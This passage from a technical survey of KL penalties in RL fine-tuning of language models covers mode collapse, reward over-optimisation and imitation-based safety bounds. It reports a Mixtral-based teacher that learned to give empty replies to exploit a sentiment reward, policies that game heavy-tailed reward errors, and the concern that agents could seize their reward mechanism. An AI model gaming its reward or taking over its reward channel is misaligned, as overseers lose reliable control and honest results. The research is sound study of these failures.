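When rewards and starting probabilities both differ, β determines which answer the optimum prefers. In another simulation, one mode had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference. The other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. They are equally likely when

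β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

At β = 0.15, the familiar mode is 1.3 times as likely as the better one under the optimal policy. At 0.10, the better mode is 1.8 times as likely, and at 0.01 it is about 10 billion times as likely. Their probabilities are within a factor of two of each other only when β is between about 0.10 and 0.21.

An entropy bonus of weight η, like the one in FERPO, raises π0 to the power β/(β+η) in the optimal policy. With η = β, a 15-to-1 ratio between equally good answers shrinks to 3.9 to 1, but the bonus also makes unlikely wrong answers more common.

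### Evening out the good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a more selective correction, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). For each batch of answers, it works as follows:

1. Set a reward threshold above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers, choose the one with the highest probability under π0 as the anchor z.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β [log π0(z) − log π0(y)].
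4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

In the tilted target, the extra term cancels π0(y), so every good answer y gets the same probability, proportional to π0(z) exp(r(z)/β). The change in reward can be tiny. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under π0, then at β = 0.001 the rarer one's reward is 1.0027 instead of 1.

To test MARA, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the required format. In all but one run with the ordinary objective, the model ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. In many runs with MARA, the model learned to give both numbers about equally often while still using the correct format.

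They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests and scored it with a reward model that it had not trained on:

| Method | Reward | Functionally distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

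The MARA runs used an RLOO-style algorithm, so RLOO is the closest comparison. The forward version gave more distinct answers than RLOO, and the difference was about twice its uncertainty. The reverse version's gain was within the uncertainty, and neither version recovered the starting model's semantic diversity. In two drug-discovery tasks, MARA found about 4% more unique molecules above the lower of two score thresholds for the same number of evaluations. Broader structural variety was about the same with and without MARA.

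MARA's optimum has a drawback for long texts, because it gives the same probability to every string that passes the threshold. If the reward checks only the final number, nonsense strings that happen to end in the right number far outnumber sensible solutions. Among passing answers, MARA in effect replaces the penalty towards π0 with an entropy bonus, so the reference no longer favours readable ones. MARA is safest when few answers can pass, as in the task with 1 and 2, or when the reward also measures quality.

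### Right-or-wrong rewards

Verifiable rewards are usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a policy that always repeats one correct answer gets the same average reward as one that produces thousands of different correct answers. Dymetman shows that the reverse penalty breaks this tie in favour of the filtered model, which is the reference policy restricted to its correct answers. The tilted target approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero.

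If the reference is right with probability A, the tilted target is right with probability

μ = A exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A exp(1/β))

Tilting multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by one factor and those of all wrong answers by another, so the divergence between the target and the reference is the smallest that the event bound allows at the target's accuracy. It never exceeds −log A, which is 2.3 nats for a model that is right 10% of the time. That model reaches 90% accuracy at β = 0.23, and one that starts at 50% reaches it at β = 0.45. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing a target accuracy and calculating β from it. At β = 0.01, the target is almost exactly the filtered model, even on a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts.

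Pass@k, a common measure of diversity, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Models trained with verifiable rewards often beat their starting model at k = 1 but fall behind it at large k. The tilted target policy is at least as likely as the reference to solve each training problem, so its pass@k on those problems is at least as high for every k. A decline must therefore come from training that did not reach the target policy, or from side effects on problems outside the training set.

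Pass@k falls when some problems become harder for the model to solve at all. It does not measure how many different correct solutions the model gives, so a model that always wrote the same correct solution to each problem would score 100%.

### How training loses answers that the optimum keeps

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the way training weights its updates. They analyse a softmax policy over outcomes under gradient ascent on reward with no penalty. For any two outcomes i and j, the log-ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate

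pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage. If two outcomes are equally good, the more likely one gets the larger update, because training samples it more often. That makes it more likely still.

Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of giving one correct answer, a 20% chance of giving another, and a 50% chance of giving a wrong one. The first answer initially makes up 60% of the model's correct answers. According to the equation, that share rises to 83% by the time the model is right 99% of the time, and to 97% by the time it is right 99.99% of the time, even though both correct answers earn the same reward.

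The collapse depends on the optimisation algorithm, although Sinha and colleagues describe it as inevitable whatever the algorithm. Natural gradient ascent, for example, changes the log-ratio at the rate aᵢ − aⱼ, which is zero for equally good outcomes, so the shares would stay at 60% and 40% while accuracy rose. The drift comes from combining the reward objective with ordinary gradients on a softmax policy.

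They also apply their conclusion to training with a KL penalty. In principle, though, a reverse penalty does change the outcome, because the tilted target would restore the 60:40 split. At β = 0.001, however, moving from 83:17 back to 60:40 reduces the divergence by about 0.12 nats, which is worth only about 0.0001 units of reward. Gradient noise can easily hide so small an incentive.

The proposed correction divides each reward by how often that outcome appears in the group of sampled answers, which makes the final probabilities proportional to reward. On a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. The corrected version's distance from the intended distribution was 0.003, against 0.028 for GRPO. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The method works only when outcomes recur often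 enough to count. In mathematics, counting final answers would not distinguish different methods of reaching the same number.

A toy language model from Dymetman collapses even with a KL penalty and exact gradients. It writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and an answer is correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible answers are therefore correct, and the starting model is right about 35% of the time. The learner sees only the middle token when it chooses the last one. Training gave:

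| β | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many answers |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |

The learner's limited memory explains only part of the lost diversity. Dymetman attributes the collapse to this limit, which prevents the learner from representing the filtered model. But a learner of this kind can keep three of the nine correct answers and still never make a mistake, for instance by starting with 0, choosing any middle token, and ending with 0. This policy, which gradient ascent did not find, is as accurate as always writing 000 and closer to the reference, so it scores higher on the penalised objective. If the reference gave all 27 answers equal probability, the divergence would be 2.2 nats for this policy and 3.3 for always writing 000.

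A further test supports this interpretation. When the learner received both earlier tokens as input, and so could represent the filtered model, training from the starting model still collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution for a moderate β instead greatly reduced the collapse.

Fitting the limited learner to the filtered model with forward KL preserved much more variety, but the learner answered correctly only 39% of the time, barely more often than the starting model. A learner that cannot represent the filtered model may have to give many wrong answers to cover all the correct ones.

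### What happens to pass@k under a forward penalty

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identifies the reverse direction of the penalty as a primary cause of falling pass@k. Its method samples eight answers from the starting model for each training question. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, questions with at least six correct answers go into a "near-perfect" set. The learner trains on that set with a forward KL penalty, which amounts to cloning the starting model's correct answers, and trains on the remaining questions for reward with no penalty. A variant uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL from each policy to the midpoint between them.

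They trained the model to write database queries on a dataset called Bird, then also tested it on queries from a different dataset, Spider, and on mathematics. The figures are percentages:

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
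| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL method | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon method | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the two KL directions did about equally well. The forward method did better on tasks outside the training data. The reverse penalty did not protect performance on Spider, and on mathematics it did worse than no penalty. This pattern looks more like forgetting than a preference for one correct answer over another.

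These runs differ in more than the direction of the penalty. The forward method uses only questions that the starting model nearly always solves, and only its correct answers to them. Training on those answers could preserve old skills whatever the loss is called. When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen-Shannon term and the reward to every question, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the starting model, but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO.

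Pass@k does not always fall during training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@k rose from 65.4% to 67.7% after training on mathematics with GRPO, to 68.0% with reverse KL, and to 70.4% with the forward-KL method.

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues measured variety directly, starting from a model that used five styles of solution. After training with a reverse KL penalty, the model gave most of its answers in one style, while training with forward KL preserved considerably more styles. The filtered model would have kept every style that sometimes led to a correct answer, so the reverse penalty's optimum does not explain this collapse. The experiment is evidence that forward KL helps during training, when the learner is drifting away from answers it should keep.

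### When the model chooses between strategies

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a set of answers that gradient updates tend to strengthen or weaken together. They find that these sets roughly match recognisable solution methods. One of their theorems predicts that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and answer length, training with GRPO or either of two related algorithms without a KL penalty moves most of the probability for each question to a single strategy.

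Another theorem shows that a fixed KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty cannot always prevent this. If the best strategy's average reward exceeds the next best strategy's by a large enough multiple of β, the optimal policy uses the best strategy almost exclusively. For KL, the threshold follows from the tilted target. For example, if the reference uses the best strategy 10% of the time and all the others have equal success rates, then at β = 0.001 an advantage of 0.7 percentage points in success rate raises the best strategy's share to 99%.

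This result is compatible with the filtered model keeping every correct answer, because Huang and colleagues treat each strategy's success rate as fixed. Suppose the reference uses two strategies equally often, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 50%. A learner that can drop individual wrong answers will use them 55% and 45% of the time. A learner that can only choose between whole strategies will, at β = 0.001, use the first e¹⁰⁰ times as often as the second. Real models are somewhere in between, because an update on one answer also affects similar ones. The theorem is therefore most relevant when training reduces a model's use of a method more easily than it reduces the model's mistakes with that method.

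Their own training method, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with four solution methods per question. It then penalises KL(uniform || q), where q is a softmax of how much the log-probability of each method's correct answers has grown since training began. The uniform distribution comes first, so the penalty is large if any method falls far behind. Results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four attempts, were:

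| Method | AIME26 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3% | 81.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.3% | 82.2% |
| GRPO with Jensen-Shannon penalty | 40.0% | 81.8% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 86.8% |

Adding the prompts to GRPO without the balancing penalty left both scores unchanged, so the prompts alone do not explain the gain. Huang and colleagues also report that accuracy on AIME26 eventually dropped abruptly for every baseline, including those with a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty. They attribute this failure, which is more serious than lost variety, to the model running out of usable strategies.

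### Telling the causes apart

The explanations are compatible because they concern different things:

| Proposed cause of lost variety | Source | Optimum or path of training |
|---|---|---|
| A low β magnifies small reward gaps | GX-Chen and colleagues | Optimum |
| The learner cannot represent the filtered model | Dymetman | Optimum, though the path caused part of the collapse in the example |
| Likelier answers get larger updates | Sinha and colleagues | Path, without a penalty |
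| The penalty runs in the reverse direction | Li and colleagues | Mostly path, judging by the experiments |
| Strategies compete until one dominates | Huang and colleagues | Path, without a penalty |
| A fixed penalty is too weak to preserve strategies | Huang and colleagues | Optimum, if success rates are fixed |

With right-or-wrong rewards, a developer can check why the policy lost diversity. At the tilted target, log[π(y)/π0(y)] is the same for every correct answer to a prompt. If the log-ratios differ widely between correct answers, training has changed the answers' relative probabilities, which the tilted target leaves unchanged. A different training procedure may then help, such as starting with a larger β and lowering it gradually. If the log-ratios agree and the answers still lack variety, the reference strongly favoured a few of them, and only a different reward or reference will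 change the optimum.

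## Why a small divergence may not keep behaviour close to the demonstrator's

A learner close to the reference policy can still do things the demonstrator would never do, although designers often treat the KL penalty as a safety measure against this. The penalty fails to rule those things out if the reference itself gives them some probability. It can also fail with a perfect reference, if a flawed reward is extremely high for a few rare answers.

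### The gap between the demonstrator and the clone

Cloning makes KL(πD || π0) small, where πD is the demonstrator's policy. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, this divergence, measured over whole episodes, shrinks roughly in proportion to (log N)²/N as the number of demonstrations N grows. The penalty then keeps KL(π || π0) small. But a designer who wants to rule out actions the demonstrator would never take needs KL(π || πD) to be small, and small values of the other two divergences do not guarantee that.

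Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give a minimal example with a coin. Suppose the demonstrator's coin never lands heads, the clone's coin lands heads 1% of the time, and the learner copies the clone exactly. Then

KL(πD || π0) = −log 0.99 = 0.01 nats

KL(π || π0) = 0

KL(π || πD) = ∞

The last divergence is infinite if the clone's coin has any chance of landing heads, however small. Reinforcement learning can also amplify the clone's error. By the event bound, a reverse KL of 1 nat is enough to raise the probability of heads from 1% to 36%.

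More demonstrations increase the divergence that such behaviour produces, but slowly. The clone in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* uses the same count-based estimate as Wagenmaker and colleagues. With two actions, always taking the one that the demonstrator avoids gives a divergence of 4.6 nats after 100 demonstrated visits to a state, and only 13.8 after a million. In a state that no demonstration covers, always taking either action gives log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many demonstrations there are of other states.

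### What an ideal imitator cannot rule out

That clone treats every state separately, whereas a good imitator generalises from familiar situations to new ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore study a Bayesian imitator, ξ, which gives each of many possible models of the demonstrator a prior weight, updates the weights on the demonstrations, and predicts using the weighted average of the models' predictions. Their version uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that includes every computable model and gives a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler models start with more weight.

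Their main theorem concerns what happens after an event that has never occurred before. At that point there is always a policy that earns almost the highest achievable reward and has a limited divergence from the imitator. The limit is low if the reward and the event both have short descriptions, and it does not depend on the amount of training data. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any model of the demonstrator, and write a modified program that makes the same predictions until event E occurs and then predicts a near-optimal reward-seeking policy, π*.
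2. If the modification adds at most Δ bits, the new program's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Before E occurs, the two programs make identical predictions, so no demonstration can favour one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. When E occurs, models that predict π* therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

The imitator thus gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π* gives it. The log-ratio can never exceed Δ log 2, so

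KL(π* || ξ) ≤ Δ log 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given object. U is the function being maximised, such as the sum of rewards, and v is any value below the best achievable one. vξ is v times the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The search for π* requires this number as an input. The constant d covers the code for the search.

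The 2024 version of the paper states the bound as Δ/log 2. The proof gives Δ log 2 nats (Δ bits), so the printed bound is valid but about twice as large as it needs to be.

The bound covers everything π* does for the rest of its lifetime, so it matters more for long-running agents than for short answers. If Δ is 1,000 bits (125 bytes of code), the bound is 693 nats. An agent that diverges by 0.01 nats per token reaches that total in about 69,000 tokens. A limit of 20 nats for one conversation corresponds to only 29 bits, which is probably too few to describe a search for a near-optimal policy.

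Extra training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is partly because new events keep occurring as time passes. An agent's 10^100th step, for example, happens only once and has a very short description. The learner can imitate the reference without any KL penalty until such an event, then switch to different behaviour.

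Whether this is dangerous depends on the reward. If the reward is accurate, the designer wants a near-optimal policy. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents that could get the most reward by taking control of the mechanism that assigns it, something no demonstrator did.

They also show that reverse KL is safer than total variation distance, another common measure. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any event. If the learner takes an action 10% of the time and the reference never takes it, the total variation can be as low as 0.1, but the reverse KL is infinite. Under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the flawed objective become more likely, even if the reference copies the demonstrator perfectly.

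### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a language model, using Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model, as the reference. The learner wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and an unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was a separate model's score, from 0 to 1, for positive sentiment in each student reply. Episodes lasted 256 tokens. Training adjusted a single layer, which used Mixtral's internal activations to alter its next-token probabilities.

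An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. Once the learner found a rewarding strategy, a small penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so prevented it from learning. Cohen and colleagues instead built a policy whose total divergence over an episode was limited to a budget, which rose during the first half of training to either 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its learner earned much less reward.

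The learners drifted towards empty replies. When the teacher's message is empty, the student's reply tends to be empty too, and the sentiment model gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Short exchanges also fit more rewards into 256 tokens. With a budget of 20 nats, both sides settled into empty replies, and the learner switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, the learner used almost the whole budget moving towards empty replies and got there only part of the time.

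GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the policy with less optimisation:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 10-nat learner | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral over the 20-nat learner | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat learner over the 20-nat learner | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the learner moved further from the people Mixtral imitates than from Mixtral itself. If a policy always behaves in a certain way and stays within a KL budget of 10 nats, the reference must behave that way at least once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, attempts. They doubt that as many as one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you."

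This is a judgement about plausibility, since they did not search the training data. The figure of 22,000 also applies only to a learner that is always silent. A learner that is silent half the time could stay within 10 nats even if the reference was silent only once in two billion attempts. The argument is therefore weaker for the 10-nat learner, which was silent only some of the time.

### Total divergence and divergence per token

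Most of the divergence in these transcripts came from the first few empty replies. Mixtral predicts each reply from the conversation so far, so after several empty replies it assigns a high probability to another one, and continuing the pattern adds very little divergence.

Suppose that starting a pattern costs 15 nats and continuing it costs 0.005 nats per token:

| Length of episode (tokens) | Total KL (nats) | KL per token (nats) |
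|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16.3 | 0.064 |
| 512 | 17.6 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 65 | 0.0065 |

The behaviour is equally strange in every row, but the average divergence per token falls by a factor of ten. A low average in a training log may therefore mean only that the episodes were long.

Cohen and colleagues tested this by retraining the learners on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Despite this tighter limit, the 10-nat learner gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat learner gave them more often. The researchers recommend that developers think in terms of total KL.

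Conversation length has a similar effect under an ordinary penalty. At β = 0.1, a 15-nat switch incurs a penalty of 1.5 units of reward. If the new pattern adds 0.1 units of reward per exchange, it offsets that penalty after 15 exchanges, ignoring the small penalty for continuing the pattern. A penalty strong enough to prevent the switch in short conversations may therefore be too weak in long ones.

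### How far the argument reaches

Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, and Mixtral does not keep an explicit list of models of the people who wrote its training text. The theorem applies to real networks only to the extent that they generalise similarly to Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues treat the theorem as a warning about increasingly careful and open-minded imitators. The conference version of the paper, *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), describes the systems of the time as too weak to show the failure exactly.

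The experiment supports part of the argument, because it shows a learner using a small amount of KL to turn an imitator towards simple behaviour. It does not test the premise that near-optimal policies are simple because a short program can search for them. Silence was probably close to optimal for this reward, but it would be simple even if it earned no reward. Mixtral may also have continued the silence because language models tend to continue patterns in their context, rather than because of anything resembling Bayesian uncertainty about the teacher.

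In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, readers disagree about whether a designer should want to stay this close to the demonstrator. One objects that the approach stops working when people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Winning at chess or curing malaria may require steps that no demonstrator would take, even though the result is easy to reward. Another replies that if one can extrapolate the reward to a new situation, one can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The objection is about what the method can achieve, so it does not affect the theorem, which is about what the penalty fails to prevent.

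Another suggestion in that discussion is to check a high-level summary of the text as well as its tokens. By the data-processing inequality, summaries of two policies' texts cannot diverge more than the texts themselves. The check would therefore help only if it used a separate model of normal summaries that gave repeated silence a lower probability than the token-level reference does.

### A reference that asks for help

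Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The pessimistic imitator ranks the models of the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps a model only if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

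For example, take three models and set α to 0.2. The last model's weight of 0.1 is below 0.2 × 1, so the imitator drops it:

| | Weight | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Model 3 (dropped) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bayesian average | | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The pessimistic imitator asks for help with probability 0.4. If Model 1 is correct, the demonstrator never takes action C. A learner that always takes C has a divergence of only 1.66 nats from the Bayesian average but an infinite divergence from the pessimistic imitator.

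The guarantee requires the true model of the demonstrator to be among those considered. If α is less than δ times that model's prior weight, the imitator keeps the true model at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so

KL(π || pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π || πD)

Any limit on the first divergence then also limits the second. This is the guarantee that ordinary cloning lacks.

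The drawback is that the imitator sometimes has to stop and wait for a person. The guarantee may also require the imitator to be very pessimistic. If the true model takes 1,000 bits to describe, α has to be below δ × 2^(−1000), so the imitator would discard very few models and ask for help whenever the remaining models' predictions differed. The cube of its probability of asking, summed over all time, is finite, so requests must become rarer, but possibly slowly. For example, a probability of t^(−0.34) at step t satisfies this condition and is still about 0.9% at the millionth step.

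Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal because the exact imitator has to track a posterior over infinitely many programs, and nobody knew how to approximate it with a reasonable amount of computation. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that it covers every plausible model of the demonstrator. Rudner and colleagues' ensembles of cloned networks did not meet that standard, because they were still overconfident in some unfamiliar states.

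### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

A flawed reward is still dangerous when the reference policy is perfect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the error. They find that how much a learner can raise U without improving V depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the reference are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL from the reference. This policy raises the total probability of answers with rewards above a threshold t to c/t, which raises the average reward by at least about c. The KL falls towards zero as t grows, because the policy gives these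 answers less often and they are not extremely rare under the reference.

As an example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. Its standard deviation is only 0.87. Let the learner raise the probability of errors above t to 10/t and leave everything else in proportion:

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | Reverse KL (nats) | Gain in average error | Largest gain if errors were normal |
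|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 15 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 15 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 | 0.02 |

The last column assumes normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, for which the largest gain is √(2 KL). In the bottom row, the learner matches the reference policy in 99,999 of every 100,000 answers and still gains 15 units of reward from the rest. If quality is independent of the error, the learner's answers are no better on average than the reference policy's.

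When the reward is heavy-tailed, the tilted target does not exist, because its constant Z, the reference policy's average of exp(reward/β), is infinite for every β. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum, and training will not necessarily find the policies in the table. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, possibly with some real improvement in quality.

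They worry more about training that limits the KL to a fixed value. Once the average reward is high, the learner can raise it further by making rare errors more extreme, while giving up quality to stay within the limit.

Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are independent of quality. Suppose quality and error are independent and normal, each with standard deviation 1. The tilted target raises both averages by 1/β, so half of any gain in reward comes from better quality. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that with independent, light-tailed errors and unbounded quality, average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

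The assumption that the reward's error is independent of quality is a strong one, however. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with standard deviation 1. The reward is exact except when quality is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. The highest rewards then go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality approaches 0 as selection gets stricter. It should approach 1, because the highest rewards go mostly to answers near the top of the mediocre range, but they are still right that selection stops improving quality.

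To see how common heavy tails are, they examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's rewards for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. It was unclear whether the larger model's rewards for random tokens were heavy-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

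This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but it is weak evidence about other rewards. For example, a trading agent rewarded with its profits would have a heavy-tailed reward, because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it also gives every loss beyond the clipping limit the same reward, however large the loss is.

Right-or-wrong rewards avoid the problem because they are bounded. If a reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy's average reward can differ from the reference policy's by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.1 at a KL of 0.02 nats. This limits the learner's gain in reward, but not harm that the reward does not measure.

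### Over-optimisation without heavy tails

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models on an imperfect reward model and scored the results with a separate reward that represented true quality. As optimisation continued, this score rose and then fell. If reward models have light-tailed errors, heavy tails do not explain the fall.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer, since answers that exploit the model may have features people dislike. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the penalty lets the learner amplify simple, rewarded behaviour that the demonstrators would not show. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, offer the statistical explanation that KL is a poor measure of how inaccurate the reward model becomes as the learner moves away from the reference.

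Designers usually fit a reward model to answers sampled from the reference policy, so it can be very wrong about rare answers without a large average error. If its mean squared error on the reference policy's answers is 0.0001, its error on a particular answer with probability q can be as large as √(0.0001/q). This bound is 0.32 for an answer with probability one in a thousand and 10 for one in a million. A policy that always gives that answer has a reverse KL divergence from the reference policy of 6.9 nats in the first case and 13.8 in the second, so the divergence doubles while the possible error grows about 32-fold.

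### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

Huang and colleagues propose adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence:

D(π || π0) = ½ Σ π0(a) [π(a)/π0(a) − 1]²

Apart from constants, this is the learner's average of π/π0, whereas reverse KL is its average of log(π/π0). If the learner always takes an action that has probability one in a million under the reference policy, the penalty is about 500,000, compared with 13.8 for reverse KL. The square root of the average ratio also limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the learner moves away from the reference.

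Their algorithm, χPO, modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO represents the reward as β log(π/π0) plus a constant for each prompt. χPO replaces the logarithm with π/π0 + log(π/π0), which corresponds to penalising both the KL and χ² divergences. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy does. With both penalties, the limit is roughly 11 times.

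An example from the paper shows the effect. The reference takes a safe action, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare actions each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One has a true reward of 1 and the other has 0. A fourth action, also worth 0, makes up the rest. The data may contain neither rare action, in which case the fitted reward can confuse the two. For n = 1,000, the optimal policies under this mistaken reward are:

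| β | KL: bad rare action | KL: true reward | Both penalties: bad rare action | Both penalties: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 2.4% | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.43 |

The reference earns 0.25. With a well-chosen β, KL alone does nearly as well here, but with a β slightly too small it does disastrously. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder problem on which DPO does badly at every β. Adding a cloning loss towards the reference, which amounts to a forward KL penalty, does not fix this.

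They prove that χPO can perform nearly as well as any policy whose answers the reference gives often enough, if the policies under training include the optimum and the rewards are bounded. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the average of π/π0 over that policy's answers. A limit on KL does not by itself ensure this coverage. At the threshold of 10,000 in the heavy-tail example, the KL is 0.02 nats, but the learner gives the answers with extreme errors a billion times as often as the reference does. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) constrains reverse KL in its method and accordingly states coverage as a separate assumption.

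A chi-squared penalty also helps with some heavy-tailed errors. If the error has standard deviation σ under the reference, the learner can raise the average error by at most σ√(2D). The power-law error in the example has a finite standard deviation, so a small chi-squared divergence rules out the 15-unit gain. The penalty can still fail when the error has infinite variance.

A chi-squared penalty would not change the coin example, because a learner that copies the clone has zero divergence from it by either measure. For the silent teacher, it would penalise the initial switch far more heavily, but nobody tried it in that experiment. It might also restrict harmless changes in long texts. A learner whose log-ratio averages 0.01 per token reaches a ratio of about 22,000 over 1,000 tokens, so many small changes of style could be penalised as much as one dangerous action.

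## Choosing the strength of the penalty and the policy it is anchored to

A designer who uses a KL penalty has to choose its strength and the reference policy. Both choices involve the same trade-off, because a penalty that firmly holds the learner near the demonstrations also holds it near the demonstrator's mistakes.

### Four ways to set the strength

The simplest option is a fixed coefficient, β. The penalty is weighed against the reward, so doubling every reward halves the penalty's effective strength. GRPO rescales rewards automatically, since it divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If four of eight answers are correct, a correct answer's advantage is 2 units higher than a wrong one's. If only one is correct, the gap is about 3 units. A KL term in the loss is not rescaled, so a fixed β restrains the learner less on harder problems.

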